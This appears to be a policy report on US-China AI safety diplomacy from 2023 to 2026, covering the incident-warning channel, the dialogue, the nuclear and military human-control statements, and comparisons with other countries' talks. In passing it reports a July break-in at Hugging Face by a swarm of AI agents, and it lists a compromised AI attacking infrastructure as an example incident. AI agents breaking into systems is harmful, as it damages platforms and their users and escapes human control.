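# Government-to-Government Talks on AI Safety and How Public Rhetoric Affects Them

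## What the talks are, and how public statements might affect them

In government-to-government talks on AI safety, officials of two or more states discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and what, if anything, to do about them together. The United States and China matter most because companies in those countries build the most capable systems. The two governments also compete over the technology, and their leaders often say so in public.

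Public statements and government talks can diverge widely, as they did in the week of 20 September 2026. On Sunday, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Afterwards, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), he told reporters that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Two days later, President Donald Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On Thursday, before his summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, took this as an early sign that the administration's public position and private diplomacy do not fully match. By the weekend, the two governments had announced a dialogue and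 a line for warning each other of incidents.

Something similar happened at a summit in Shenzhen in November. Trump again opposed global rules while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. A day later, Bessent announced a new understanding on military AI.

The speeches may have weakened the outcome of the talks, and a president who talked differently could have secured limits on AI development instead of a phone line. Or they may have helped, by protecting Trump from critics who would call any deal with Beijing a surrender. It is also possible that the channel would have come about whatever anyone said at the United Nations.

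### What two governments can negotiate

Some subjects within "AI risk" are much harder to negotiate than others. One way to sort them is by how much a government would lose if the other side cheated, and how hard the cheating would be to detect.

Exchanging views is the easiest kind of talks. Officials compare their concerns and try to agree on terminology. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Godek and Elmgren want a standing dialogue to begin with shared definitions of AI risks and incidents and routine information about each country's own rules. A government that hears only platitudes loses only a little time, since neither side has made promises that need checking.

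An *incident channel* is an agreed line by which one government warns the other of a serious event involving AI. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by IAPS researchers Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, gives examples of such events: an autonomous system malfunctions, thieves steal and spread the weights of a frontier model (the numbers that make up the trained system), or a compromised AI attacks infrastructure in several countries at once. Their channel would be voluntary and carry no enforceable commitments, so they count it among the least demanding instruments available to either side. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that the two countries need only admit that they share some vulnerabilities and don't have to establish strategic trust first.

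Using a channel requires more than setting it up. The sender has to believe that the other side will not exploit an embarrassing admission, and the receiver has to believe that the warning is not a cover story. Someone also has to answer the call. Elmgren and Koh recall that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

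When governments share testing methods, they begin to hand over something of value. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four dangers. Joint safety work could advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival in particular to catch up, expose secrets, or let the rival plant a hidden flaw in a shared tool. How serious these dangers are depends on the work. Writing down common procedures mostly codifies what both sides already know, while testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon draws on knowledge that governments guard closely. Bucknall and colleagues therefore judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on shared protocols and research on verification (ways to confirm that a claim about an AI system is true) than on shared evaluations or infrastructure. In a loose Cold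 War precedent, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, in the early 1960s. It could do so partly because the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

Limits on military uses of AI bind the armed forces, where successful cheating might decide a war. Compliance is also hard to observe, because satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has but not whether an officer or a program chose a target. The scope of the latest understanding is also unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent first described it as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes and then, in the same interview, as covering "major" operations. Even inspectors with full access would need to know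 which description applied.

Restraining development is the hardest, since it means giving up possible advantages in everything AI might be good for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, put the difficulty plainly: a state that holds back alone may fall behind, so it may refuse to hold back at all unless it can confirm that its rival is doing the same. Confirming it involves two jobs. Inspectors must establish that the large computing facilities a country declares are doing what it says they are doing, and that it has no undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to go about this:

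- security features built into AI chips;
- taps on the data that passes between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, power use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence work.

Methods that rely on people could start soonest, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Methods that rely on hardware will probably be possible to evade until engineers make considerable progress.

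Trust and verification can partly replace each other, which is why verification is attractive. But no check catches everything, and inspections expose secrets. A government needs more trust and more verification as the stakes rise.

Governments don't have to climb this ladder in order. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* sets out a similar path, from exchanged information and voluntary disclosure to verified limits and then a formal treaty. Roytburg reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a different sequence to the UN Security Council in September 2026: narrow bans that every country could accept, such as one on using AI to make biological weapons, then verification, and then a global alert system. Leaders can also announce a principle about military AI at any time, with or without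 checks, because promises are easy to make. The ladder ranks what a government needs before it can rely on one.

If hostile rhetoric does damage by eroding trust, it should mostly harm the agreements near the top, which depend on trust. The fact that an incident channel survived a week of hostile speeches is therefore weak evidence that a limit on development would have survived them too.

### Who talks, and what they say in public

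*Official talks*, which diplomats call Track 1, are meetings between people who have authority to speak for their governments. *Unofficial talks* bring together experts or former officials who cannot make commitments for a government (Track 2), sometimes with serving officials who attend in a private capacity (Track 1.5). They let participants try out an idea before a government has to take responsibility for it. Brookings, a Washington think tank that runs one such series with Tsinghua University, credits the series' survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust" (Brookings, 2026).

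Most of what outsiders know about official talks comes from *readouts*, the summaries that each government publishes of a meeting. Readouts are themselves public statements, written with a home audience in mind, and two governments' readouts of the same meeting can differ. The White House said in September that the United States and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration uses the term for all AI, while researchers usually reserve it for systems far beyond human ability. The Chinese account of the same agreement, in *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The Chinese commerce ministry also described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue and placed it under the existing trade consultations,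 according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Three kinds of statement are at issue.

*Race framing* describes AI development as a contest between countries that one of them will win. An invented example is "There will be one winner in AI, and it has to be us." A very clear real example is Trump's post "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* quotes.

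*Partner framing* describes the other country as sharing a danger that both must manage. A minister might say, "If either of us loses control of these systems, neither of us is safe." Bessent came close to this in New York when he asked for "a shared vision of common goals and common threats".

A *negotiability claim* is a public statement that the other side would make and keep an agreement, or that it never would. Two invented examples are "They will keep a deal that they can check" and "They will sign anything and honour none of it." In May 2026, the news outlet Semafor reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, did not then see a path to an AI channel with Beijing and was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner".

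People mix these freely. Amodei's September essay called for slower development for the sake of safety and also, as Lim and Kok note, described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world. Someone can consistently believe that there is a race and that the other side would keep an agreement. Any study that sorts speakers into hawks and doves will miss people who hold both beliefs.

### Four routes from words to agreements, and the possibility of none

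Suppose a leader says one of these things. How could it change what two governments later sign?

A public statement could make it harder for a leader to change position later. A president who vows on television that no foreign inspector will ever enter an American data centre will lose support at home if he then agrees to inspections. Political scientists call the support a leader loses by going back on a public threat or promise an *audience cost*. Audience costs can also help a negotiation, because a public promise of restraint is more believable when the leader would lose support by breaking it. Researchers use formal models of bargaining to work out when each effect should be stronger.

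A public statement could change what the rival believes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* argues that even if China is not racing at present, it may feel compelled to start if the story of a race takes hold. The opposite of such an alarm is *reassurance*, meaning words or acts that a government uses to convince a rival that it prefers mutual restraint to an advantage. On the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, AsiaOne reports. That move gave Chinese officials better evidence of American intentions that week than speeches did.

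A third possibility is that public statements change what the home public and legislature will accept. The *bargaining range* is the set of agreements that both sides prefer to having no agreement. *Political room* is the range of agreements a leader could accept without an unacceptable loss of support at home. A deal can be within the bargaining range but outside a leader's political room. For example, mutual inspection of data centres might leave both countries safer and still fail in a Senate whose members have heard for years that China cheats. On this account, race framing and pessimistic negotiability claims reduce political room, and partner framing increases it.

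Finally, statements about China may affect the talks indirectly, when people use them to argue against safety rules at home. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the claim that a country must drop safety oversight to win. Supporters of a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, which the US Congress considered in 2025, warned that without it the country would lose to China. Baker and colleagues describe technology lobbyists who used the same reasoning against safety rules in Washington, and they report that the Chinese government also backed away from stricter proposals amid talk that a failure to develop was the greater threat. A government that requires no safety tests at home has little to offer in talks abroad, and Abiri thinks the result is international declarations that can't be enforced. His article shows officials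 and companies making the argument, but it is weaker evidence that the argument succeeds, and the ten-year ban did not become law.

A serious null hypothesis is that public statements have no effect on the talks. Governments agree when their interests overlap, and their leaders say whatever their politics require. The events of September fit this rather well. After the leaders' May summit in Beijing, Elmgren and Koh had already noticed that the two governments were starting to fear similar things. The limited release of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, seemed to have shifted the White House towards more oversight, and China's 2025 emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Then in July a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. With that much shared worry, a warning line may not have depended on friendly public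 statements.

The hypothesis that public statements have no effect on the talks is hard to test. When relations sour, leaders speak harshly and talks stall, so harsh statements and stalled talks will occur together even if neither causes the other. Also, anyone who infers a government's interests from what it eventually signed can explain every outcome by interests. To test the hypothesis fairly, researchers have to specify those interests beforehand and then check whether different statements went with different results.

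No single kind of evidence does that for all four routes. The official record gives the dates and terms of agreements, so it shows whether a statement came before or after a deal, but not whether one caused the other. Bargaining theory identifies the conditions under which a rival or a voter should believe a statement, but not how often those conditions hold. Experiments can isolate cause and effect because researchers give different messages to randomly chosen groups. They bear mainly on audience costs and political room, and their subjects are mostly members of the public reading about imaginary crises. Polls measure how much room a leader has at one moment, but not what created it. Studies of political language show who talks about races and impossible deals, and in which arguments. That is the first thing to establish for the deregulation route, though a count of speeches doesn't measure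 their influence. Earlier arms control and cyber negotiations are the closest comparison, because they involved real leaders and sometimes left archives that record how the other side interpreted a speech. But there are few of them, and none concerned a technology that private companies were building this fast.

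## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, 2023 to 2026

By early December 2026, the United States and China had published matching commitments on three AI issues: humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, officials will hold a dialogue on AI, and each side will have a channel for warning the other of an AI incident. An American official has described a fourth agreement, on human involvement in military AI, but the Chinese account of the meeting where it was supposedly reached does not mention it. None of the four restricts what companies in either country may build.

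### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

The United States and China agreed to hold government talks on AI when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) gathering. Press reports beforehand had predicted a joint pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and nuclear command, but no such pledge appeared. In its readout, the White House said the leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks. Beijing's readout presented the AI dialogue as another sign of a working relationship, listing it with other areas of agreed cooperation such as counter-narcotics work and renewed contacts between the two militaries.

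The two governments needed six months to arrange a meeting. Their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for what remains the only round of that dialogue. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the White House, led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator. American officials had told reporters in advance that they expected no joint announcement and would not discuss technical collaboration.

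The American and Chinese public accounts of the Geneva talks differ mainly in their complaints. Washington called the discussion candid and constructive, and said it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing called it in-depth, professional and constructive, and said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The delegations issued no joint text and set no date for a second round.

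Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, again alongside an APEC summit, and agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the two countries' most precise commitment on AI from this period, and both governments included it in their readouts in nearly the same words. The leaders also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but that wording is vague enough to fit almost any programme.

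The United States had already adopted the nuclear commitment for its own forces in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and in the spring of 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to make the same promise. Washington was therefore asking Beijing to match an existing American policy, and neither side had to give up a weapon or a plan it was known to have. The Lima agreement required little of either side, but it still mattered because China had made no such joint statement with the United States before.

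The commitment covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon but leaves out everything that informs that decision, such as early-warning software that reports an attack or a program that ranks a leader's options and gives him four minutes to choose. It also doesn't define "control" or include any way to check compliance.

### The 2025 gap and the Beijing summit

The two governments discussed a second round of the Geneva dialogue in the summer of 2024, but they held none before Biden left office in January 2025 and none under Trump that year. Officials spent most of their 2025 meetings on tariffs, chip controls and rare earths. When Trump and Xi met near Busan in South Korea on 30 October 2025, the Chinese account listed AI as one of several promising fields for cooperation, along with fraud and infectious diseases.

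The president, most of the officials who had run the Geneva talks, and the level of tariffs between the two countries all changed at once. Any one of these changes could have stopped a dialogue that had met only once and had no fixed schedule, so the gap does not cleanly show the effect of hostile rhetoric.

AI returned to the leaders' agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opens with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Both governments have used that phrase since, but in slightly different ways. The White House based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity", while Chinese statements from September onwards put "respect" first. In November Bessent spoke of "balance and reciprocity".

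The summit seems to have set a general direction on AI more than it produced specific measures. Ten days later, Fudan University (2026) credited it with helping to move AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists on science and technology ties, was less positive. Its editors described the "uncertain promise" of the newly announced channels and wrote that important matters seemed to have gone unaddressed.

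On 21 July, Reuters reported plans for a new dialogue. Asia Times (2026) predicted that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property would lead the agenda when Xi came to Washington. Of the two, only the risks of frontier models appeared in the list of outcomes that China published in September.

### New York, 20 September 2026

Bessent and He Lifeng, who reopened the subject of AI, lead the trade negotiations between the two countries and are not technology officials. They discussed AI during what the Chinese commerce ministry counted as the eighth round of those negotiations. Global Times reports that the same session covered reciprocal tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of the truce reached in Kuala Lumpur in 2025.

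Bessent left the meeting with a specific proposal, the notification mechanism, while the Chinese side spoke only in general terms. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the consultations as "candid, in-depth and constructive", and four days later the commerce ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, used the same three adjectives for the economic discussions. His only comment on AI was that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" under the trade mechanism.

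New York was the first AI dialogue within the trade consultations, as the spokesman said, but the two governments had already held one in Geneva in May 2024, led by Chhabra and Yang, more than two years before Bessent met with He. Global Times included the qualification in its article but began its headline with "first" and left the qualification out, so people who read only the headline may conclude that the two governments had never held AI talks before.

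Adding AI to the trade talks had advantages. Bessent and He outrank the officials who met in Geneva, have direct access to their presidents, and already meet often. An AI proposal could go from their talks to a summit in four days. The drawback is that the same negotiators now handle both AI and tariffs, so a breakdown of the trade truce could also end the AI talks. Nobody has announced a separate AI team that would keep meeting if that happened.

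### The Washington summit and its two texts

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September and held his main talks with Trump at the White House on the 24th. He told Trump the two countries had even more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). He also said they should keep AI under human control, according to Yonhap's *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026).

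At first, the visit seemed likely to end without a written agreement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology on 25 September, that the presidents had finished "without a formal AI agreement", although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The White House published its outcomes shortly before midnight that night, and the Chinese foreign ministry published its English version about seven hours later.

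The two documents are the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their sentences on AI side by side. The two versions are so alike that officials must have worked from a common draft, though some differences remain.

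| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
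| Warning line | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

Both texts commit the governments to exchanging views, the least demanding form of talks. They mention benefits as well as risks, so a session only about selling AI services to hospitals would fulfill the commitment. They also refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that the governments count New York as the first session of the new dialogue.

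AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list, though the order may mean little. The wording is a better indication of priorities. In the fifth item, on trade, the two presidents endorse the results and "give instructions that they be implemented", while the AI item contains no instructions and names no ministry to do the work.

#### The name "super intelligence"

Trump had begun using the name "super intelligence" after posting that he disliked the word "AI", and the White House presented the name as something he and Xi had agreed on, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

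The American term does not appear in the Chinese foreign ministry's text or in the Xinhua account of the Shenzhen meeting two months later, in which Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence (AI)". Perhaps the Chinese negotiators agreed only that Washington could use the term in its own version. Diplomats do this fairly often, and it does no harm when everyone knows that the two terms mean the same thing.

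"SI incidents" and "AI incidents" might not always cover the same events. They do if SI means all AI, but under the narrower meaning that researchers give SI, a stolen model or a runaway trading program would not count. An official who wanted to avoid making an embarrassing call could use the American wording as an excuse. A shared definition would remove that excuse more reliably than a shared name would.

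The episode also helps in interpreting later claims. In September, and again in November on a more serious subject, the White House announced bilateral agreements that the Chinese government's own texts did not mention.

#### The military memorandum

After its list of eight items, the Chinese foreign ministry added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". An Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the one-page Chinese statement as "light on details". Still, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make the leaders' personal understanding last.

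This memorandum is separate from the AI incident channel, and the ministry's sentence about it does not mention AI. The two could easily overlap in practice. If a software fault caused an autonomous American drone to stray towards a Chinese warship, that would be both an AI incident and a military crisis, and the officers involved would need to know which line to use.

The US and Chinese militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, who is responsible for China policy at the US Department of War, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the People's Liberation Army led the two delegations. They agreed that practical communication measures were important and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which is based on the department's release. The account mentions neither a signed memorandum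 nor AI. An existing working group holds these talks every year, so they would probably have taken place without the September summit.

### What the incident channel still lacks

Neither government has announced that the channel is working. On 10 November, more than six weeks after the summit, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

The largest gap is the lack of a clear definition of which incidents count. Berkowitz noted on the day of the announcement that nobody had explained what would be serious enough to justify a call. Bessent has since given two descriptions that do not match. In New York he spoke of incidents that could affect national security, which defines them by their effects. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that before Shenzhen he spoke of each government quickly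 alerting the other when one of its own models is involved in a serious incident, which defines them by where the model came from.

In the July break-in at Hugging Face, American agents attacked an American platform, so officials in Washington could reasonably have treated it as a domestic matter. But Chinese companies also distribute their models through Hugging Face, and Beijing would have had good reason to want a warning. It could also be unclear which government should give the warning, for example if criminals in a third country downloaded a Chinese model, altered it and used it against American banks. The Americans, who can see the damage, might have to call if the duty depends on an attack's effects, but if it depends on whose model was used, it falls on Beijing, which may know nothing about the attack.

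Staffing is just as unsettled. In both countries a private company will usually learn of an incident first, so each government needs an office that companies will call and that can decide at any hour whether to tell a rival government. The Treasury has negotiated for the United States, but a finance ministry is an odd place for such an office. In China the candidates include the foreign ministry, the commerce ministry and the internet regulator. EconoTimes found that, as of 17 November, no public statement had identified who would staff the channel on either side.

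The same article noted that no statement explained what would happen after an alert. The governments would have to settle at least these points:

- whether the receiving side must acknowledge the message, and how fast;
- whether it may pass the warning on to its own companies or to allies;
- whether it promises not to exploit a weakness that the warning reveals;
- whether the sender owes a follow-up once it knows the cause.

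The promise not to exploit a weakness is the most difficult. A useful warning might have to describe a flaw before the sender has repaired it. A government that expects its rival's hackers to read the message first will wait until the repair is done, and by then the warning may be useless. Nothing in the September texts reduces that fear. Officials do not need to solve this problem in the first week, but they will have to solve it before anyone relies on the line.

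The two sides may have settled more than they have announced, since governments rarely publish the operating procedures of crisis lines. But companies would need to be told at least the reporting threshold before they could supply the information.

### The agenda for November, and a session nobody reported

Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue, which aimed to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

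This goes further than the exchange of views in the September texts. The governments would probably begin by sharing testing procedures, which reveal less than tests for dangerous abilities. Pre-release testing depends on a government having some say over releases, or at least knowing about them. Bessent did not say which American body would describe American practice to the Chinese.

He also expected the two countries to keep competing over AI while they worked together to reduce its risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Treasury's release of the speech, summarised in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), lists the AI dialogue among other new arrangements with Beijing, most of them about trade and investment.

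Neither government is known to have announced a date, delegation or result for a separate session in November, and news coverage up to early December mentions no meeting of the dialogue. Officials may still have met quietly in Shenzhen, where Bessent travelled with Trump, or the governments may have counted the presidents' own conversation as the "next exchange". A delay is at least as likely, since the Geneva round took six months to arrange after a similar promise and the September texts had allowed ten weeks at most.

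Whichever explanation is right, the missing session weakens one argument for the dialogue, which is that scheduled meetings get officials into the habit of talking, even through short periods of tension between the leaders. The first scheduled date has passed, and outsiders cannot tell whether the session took place.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the last day of the APEC summit. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The account includes remarks by Trump on keeping up the momentum and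 on Taiwan, but none on AI.

Bessent gave his account the next day in a CNBC interview, after returning to Washington. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved. He called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements and said that competition over AI would not affect it.

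Depending on which version is used, the understanding requires a great deal or nothing. Taken literally, "any military decisions" would cover the guns that both navies mount on ships to shoot down incoming missiles. These guns can select and fire at targets by themselves, because a human would be too slow. If their software counts as AI, both countries are already breaking the agreement. A ban on launching a "major military operation" without a human, by contrast, prohibits something that no government does or appears to want to do, since political leaders make the decision to start wars and are unlikely to give it up.

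Military planners argue about the question in between, which is how much a human must do when software proposes hundreds of targets a day during an operation that a human began. Bessent's second phrase, about autonomy in "major military actions", might cover this, depending on whether an air campaign counts as one action or thousands.

#### How the Shenzhen claim compares with Lima

The Lima statement is narrower than the understanding Bessent described, but stronger in nearly every other way. It specifies one decision, the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent referred to military decisions in general, and his wording changed within a few minutes.

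Bessent's wording was also weaker. The leaders at Lima spoke of human *control*, while he spoke of humans being *involved*. A person who controls a decision can refuse, but an officer with twenty seconds to approve a target chosen by a program is involved in the decision and it is doubtful that he controls it. Negotiators on autonomous weapons have argued over such words for years. Bessent was speaking on live television and may not have chosen the weaker word deliberately, but nobody can know until a text appears.

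The Lima commitment and the Shenzhen understanding differ most in the evidence for them. Both governments published the Lima commitment in matching language. The public evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is one American minister's account of a conversation between two other people, and Xinhua's report does not mention military AI. On 28 November, nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. No Chinese official is known to have confirmed it since.

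Xi's sentence about human control doesn't confirm what Bessent described, although the two are compatible, since AI that always remains under human control would also be under human control in war. Xi had already used the same idea in Washington on 24 September, when nobody claimed a military agreement, so his repeating it can't show that there was one. The sentence also covers every kind of AI, and a Chinese diplomat could accept it while rejecting any specific rule for the armed forces.

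Beijing's silence is not a denial either, since Chinese readouts leave out a good deal and the government may prefer not to discuss its military's use of AI in public. It has also had no obvious reason to contradict Bessent, whose description commits it to very little. Most likely, the presidents talked about keeping humans in charge of military force, found that they agreed, and went no further. That would be a shared sentiment rather than an agreement on military AI, which would require at least a sentence that both governments have published.

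On the same day, Trump and Xi also held a separate meeting with Russian President Vladimir Putin, and the three announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). Bessent did not connect the military AI understanding with that meeting.

### What is planned for Miami

Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in mid-December, when Trump hosts the G20 summit at his golf club in Miami. The known agenda is commercial, and AsiaOne expects the two presidents to deal with tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the trade truce, which they extended in September by only two months.

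Neither government had announced an AI item for Miami by early December. The presidents could publish the Shenzhen understanding there as a one-sentence joint statement, which would settle whether China accepts it. They could also name the offices that will run the incident channel, or set a new date for the dialogue. Bessent and He would be the natural people to prepare any of this, but they will have to finish their work on tariffs first.

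## Talks between other governments, and between unofficial experts

Other governments, including some that call each other friends, have also negotiated over AI risk. If hostile language explains why the United States and China have managed only an exchange of views and an unfinished warning line, friendlier governments should have got further. The United States and Britain have, but most countries that call China a partner have not.

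### The United States and Britain

On 1 April 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and UK Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding between their countries' AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes planned to develop a common approach to evaluating models, including methods and infrastructure, and to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also planned to explore staff exchanges and to share information across all their work, as far as laws and contracts allowed.

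The British summary uses the verb "intend" for nearly all of this, so neither country made many commitments it could be accused of breaking. But in November 2024 the institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Joint testing goes well beyond exchanging views, because testers who work side by side learn each other's methods.

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, both ministers use friendly language and mention neither a race nor a rival. Both refer to the "special relationship", and Donelan calls safe development "a shared global issue".

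Governments moved away from the word "safety" during 2025. In February the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which 61 countries and blocs supported. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By December the international network of such institutes had also dropped "safety" from its name. Yaqi Li recounts most of these changes in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), a student prize essay. Li thinks the wording matters because "safety" suggests a danger that everyone shares, while "security" suggests an advantage to defend.

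In September 2025 the US and UK signed a Technology Prosperity Deal that again paired their renamed institutes, to study what the most advanced models can do and to exchange staff. This suggests that their cooperation did not depend on the word "safety". It is only weak evidence, because neither government was defending its "security" against the other.

### Countries that call China a partner

France and China issued a joint declaration on AI during Xi's state visit to Paris in May 2024. According to Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024), the two presidents promised effective measures against AI's risks, protection for personal data and users' rights, and governance that builds on the work of the United Nations. These are principles, and Xinhua mentions no joint testing. The most concrete items in Global Times' *China, France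 release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer* (2024) are China's willingness to take part in the 2025 summit in France and its invitation to France to attend the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

The presidents described their relationship as a driving force for solving global problems. A second Global Times article that day, *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance* (2024), was blunter and presented the signing as a challenge to American dominance in AI. Some of the warmth between Paris and Beijing was therefore useful to Beijing as a message to Washington.

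The declaration doesn't seem to have led to deeper cooperation. When President Emmanuel Macron visited China in December 2025, the two governments listed the declaration among the foundations of their *Joint Statement Between the People's Republic of China and the French Republic* (2025), but they made no new commitment on AI.

France uses different language with its allies. In a September 2024 declaration, Macron and Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau based their cooperation on "shared values" (Government of Canada, 2024), a phrase that would have been awkward in a statement with China. A French-Japanese statement on the website of the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs is more specific about the danger, and calls for deeper cooperation on the safety and security risks of models with high systemic potential. But both documents are still statements, and France's friendlier relations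 with Canada and Japan show more clearly in the wording than in any promise of joint work.

Britain has gone further with China than France has, by holding a dedicated AI dialogue. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (2024), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, had urged David Lammy, then foreign secretary, to raise AI safety in Beijing as one of the few openings for cooperation. Sun Xiaobo, head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, and Chris Jones of the British Foreign Office chaired the dialogue in Beijing on 20 May 2025. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists participants from China's economic planning agency, its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator. Those four bodies had also sent officials to meet the Americans in Geneva a year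 earlier, so Beijing kept using much the same team while its talks with Washington were suspended.

Sun (2025), in *China, UK hold AI dialogue to boost safe, inclusive development*, reported for Chinese state television that China and the UK had agreed to pursue practical cooperation. A second round probably took place on 20 May 2026, exactly a year after the first. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) describes a meeting on that date with the same chairs. The matching day and month look like a dating error, but MLex, a regulatory news service, puts the meeting on a Wednesday, and the 2025 round was on a Tuesday.

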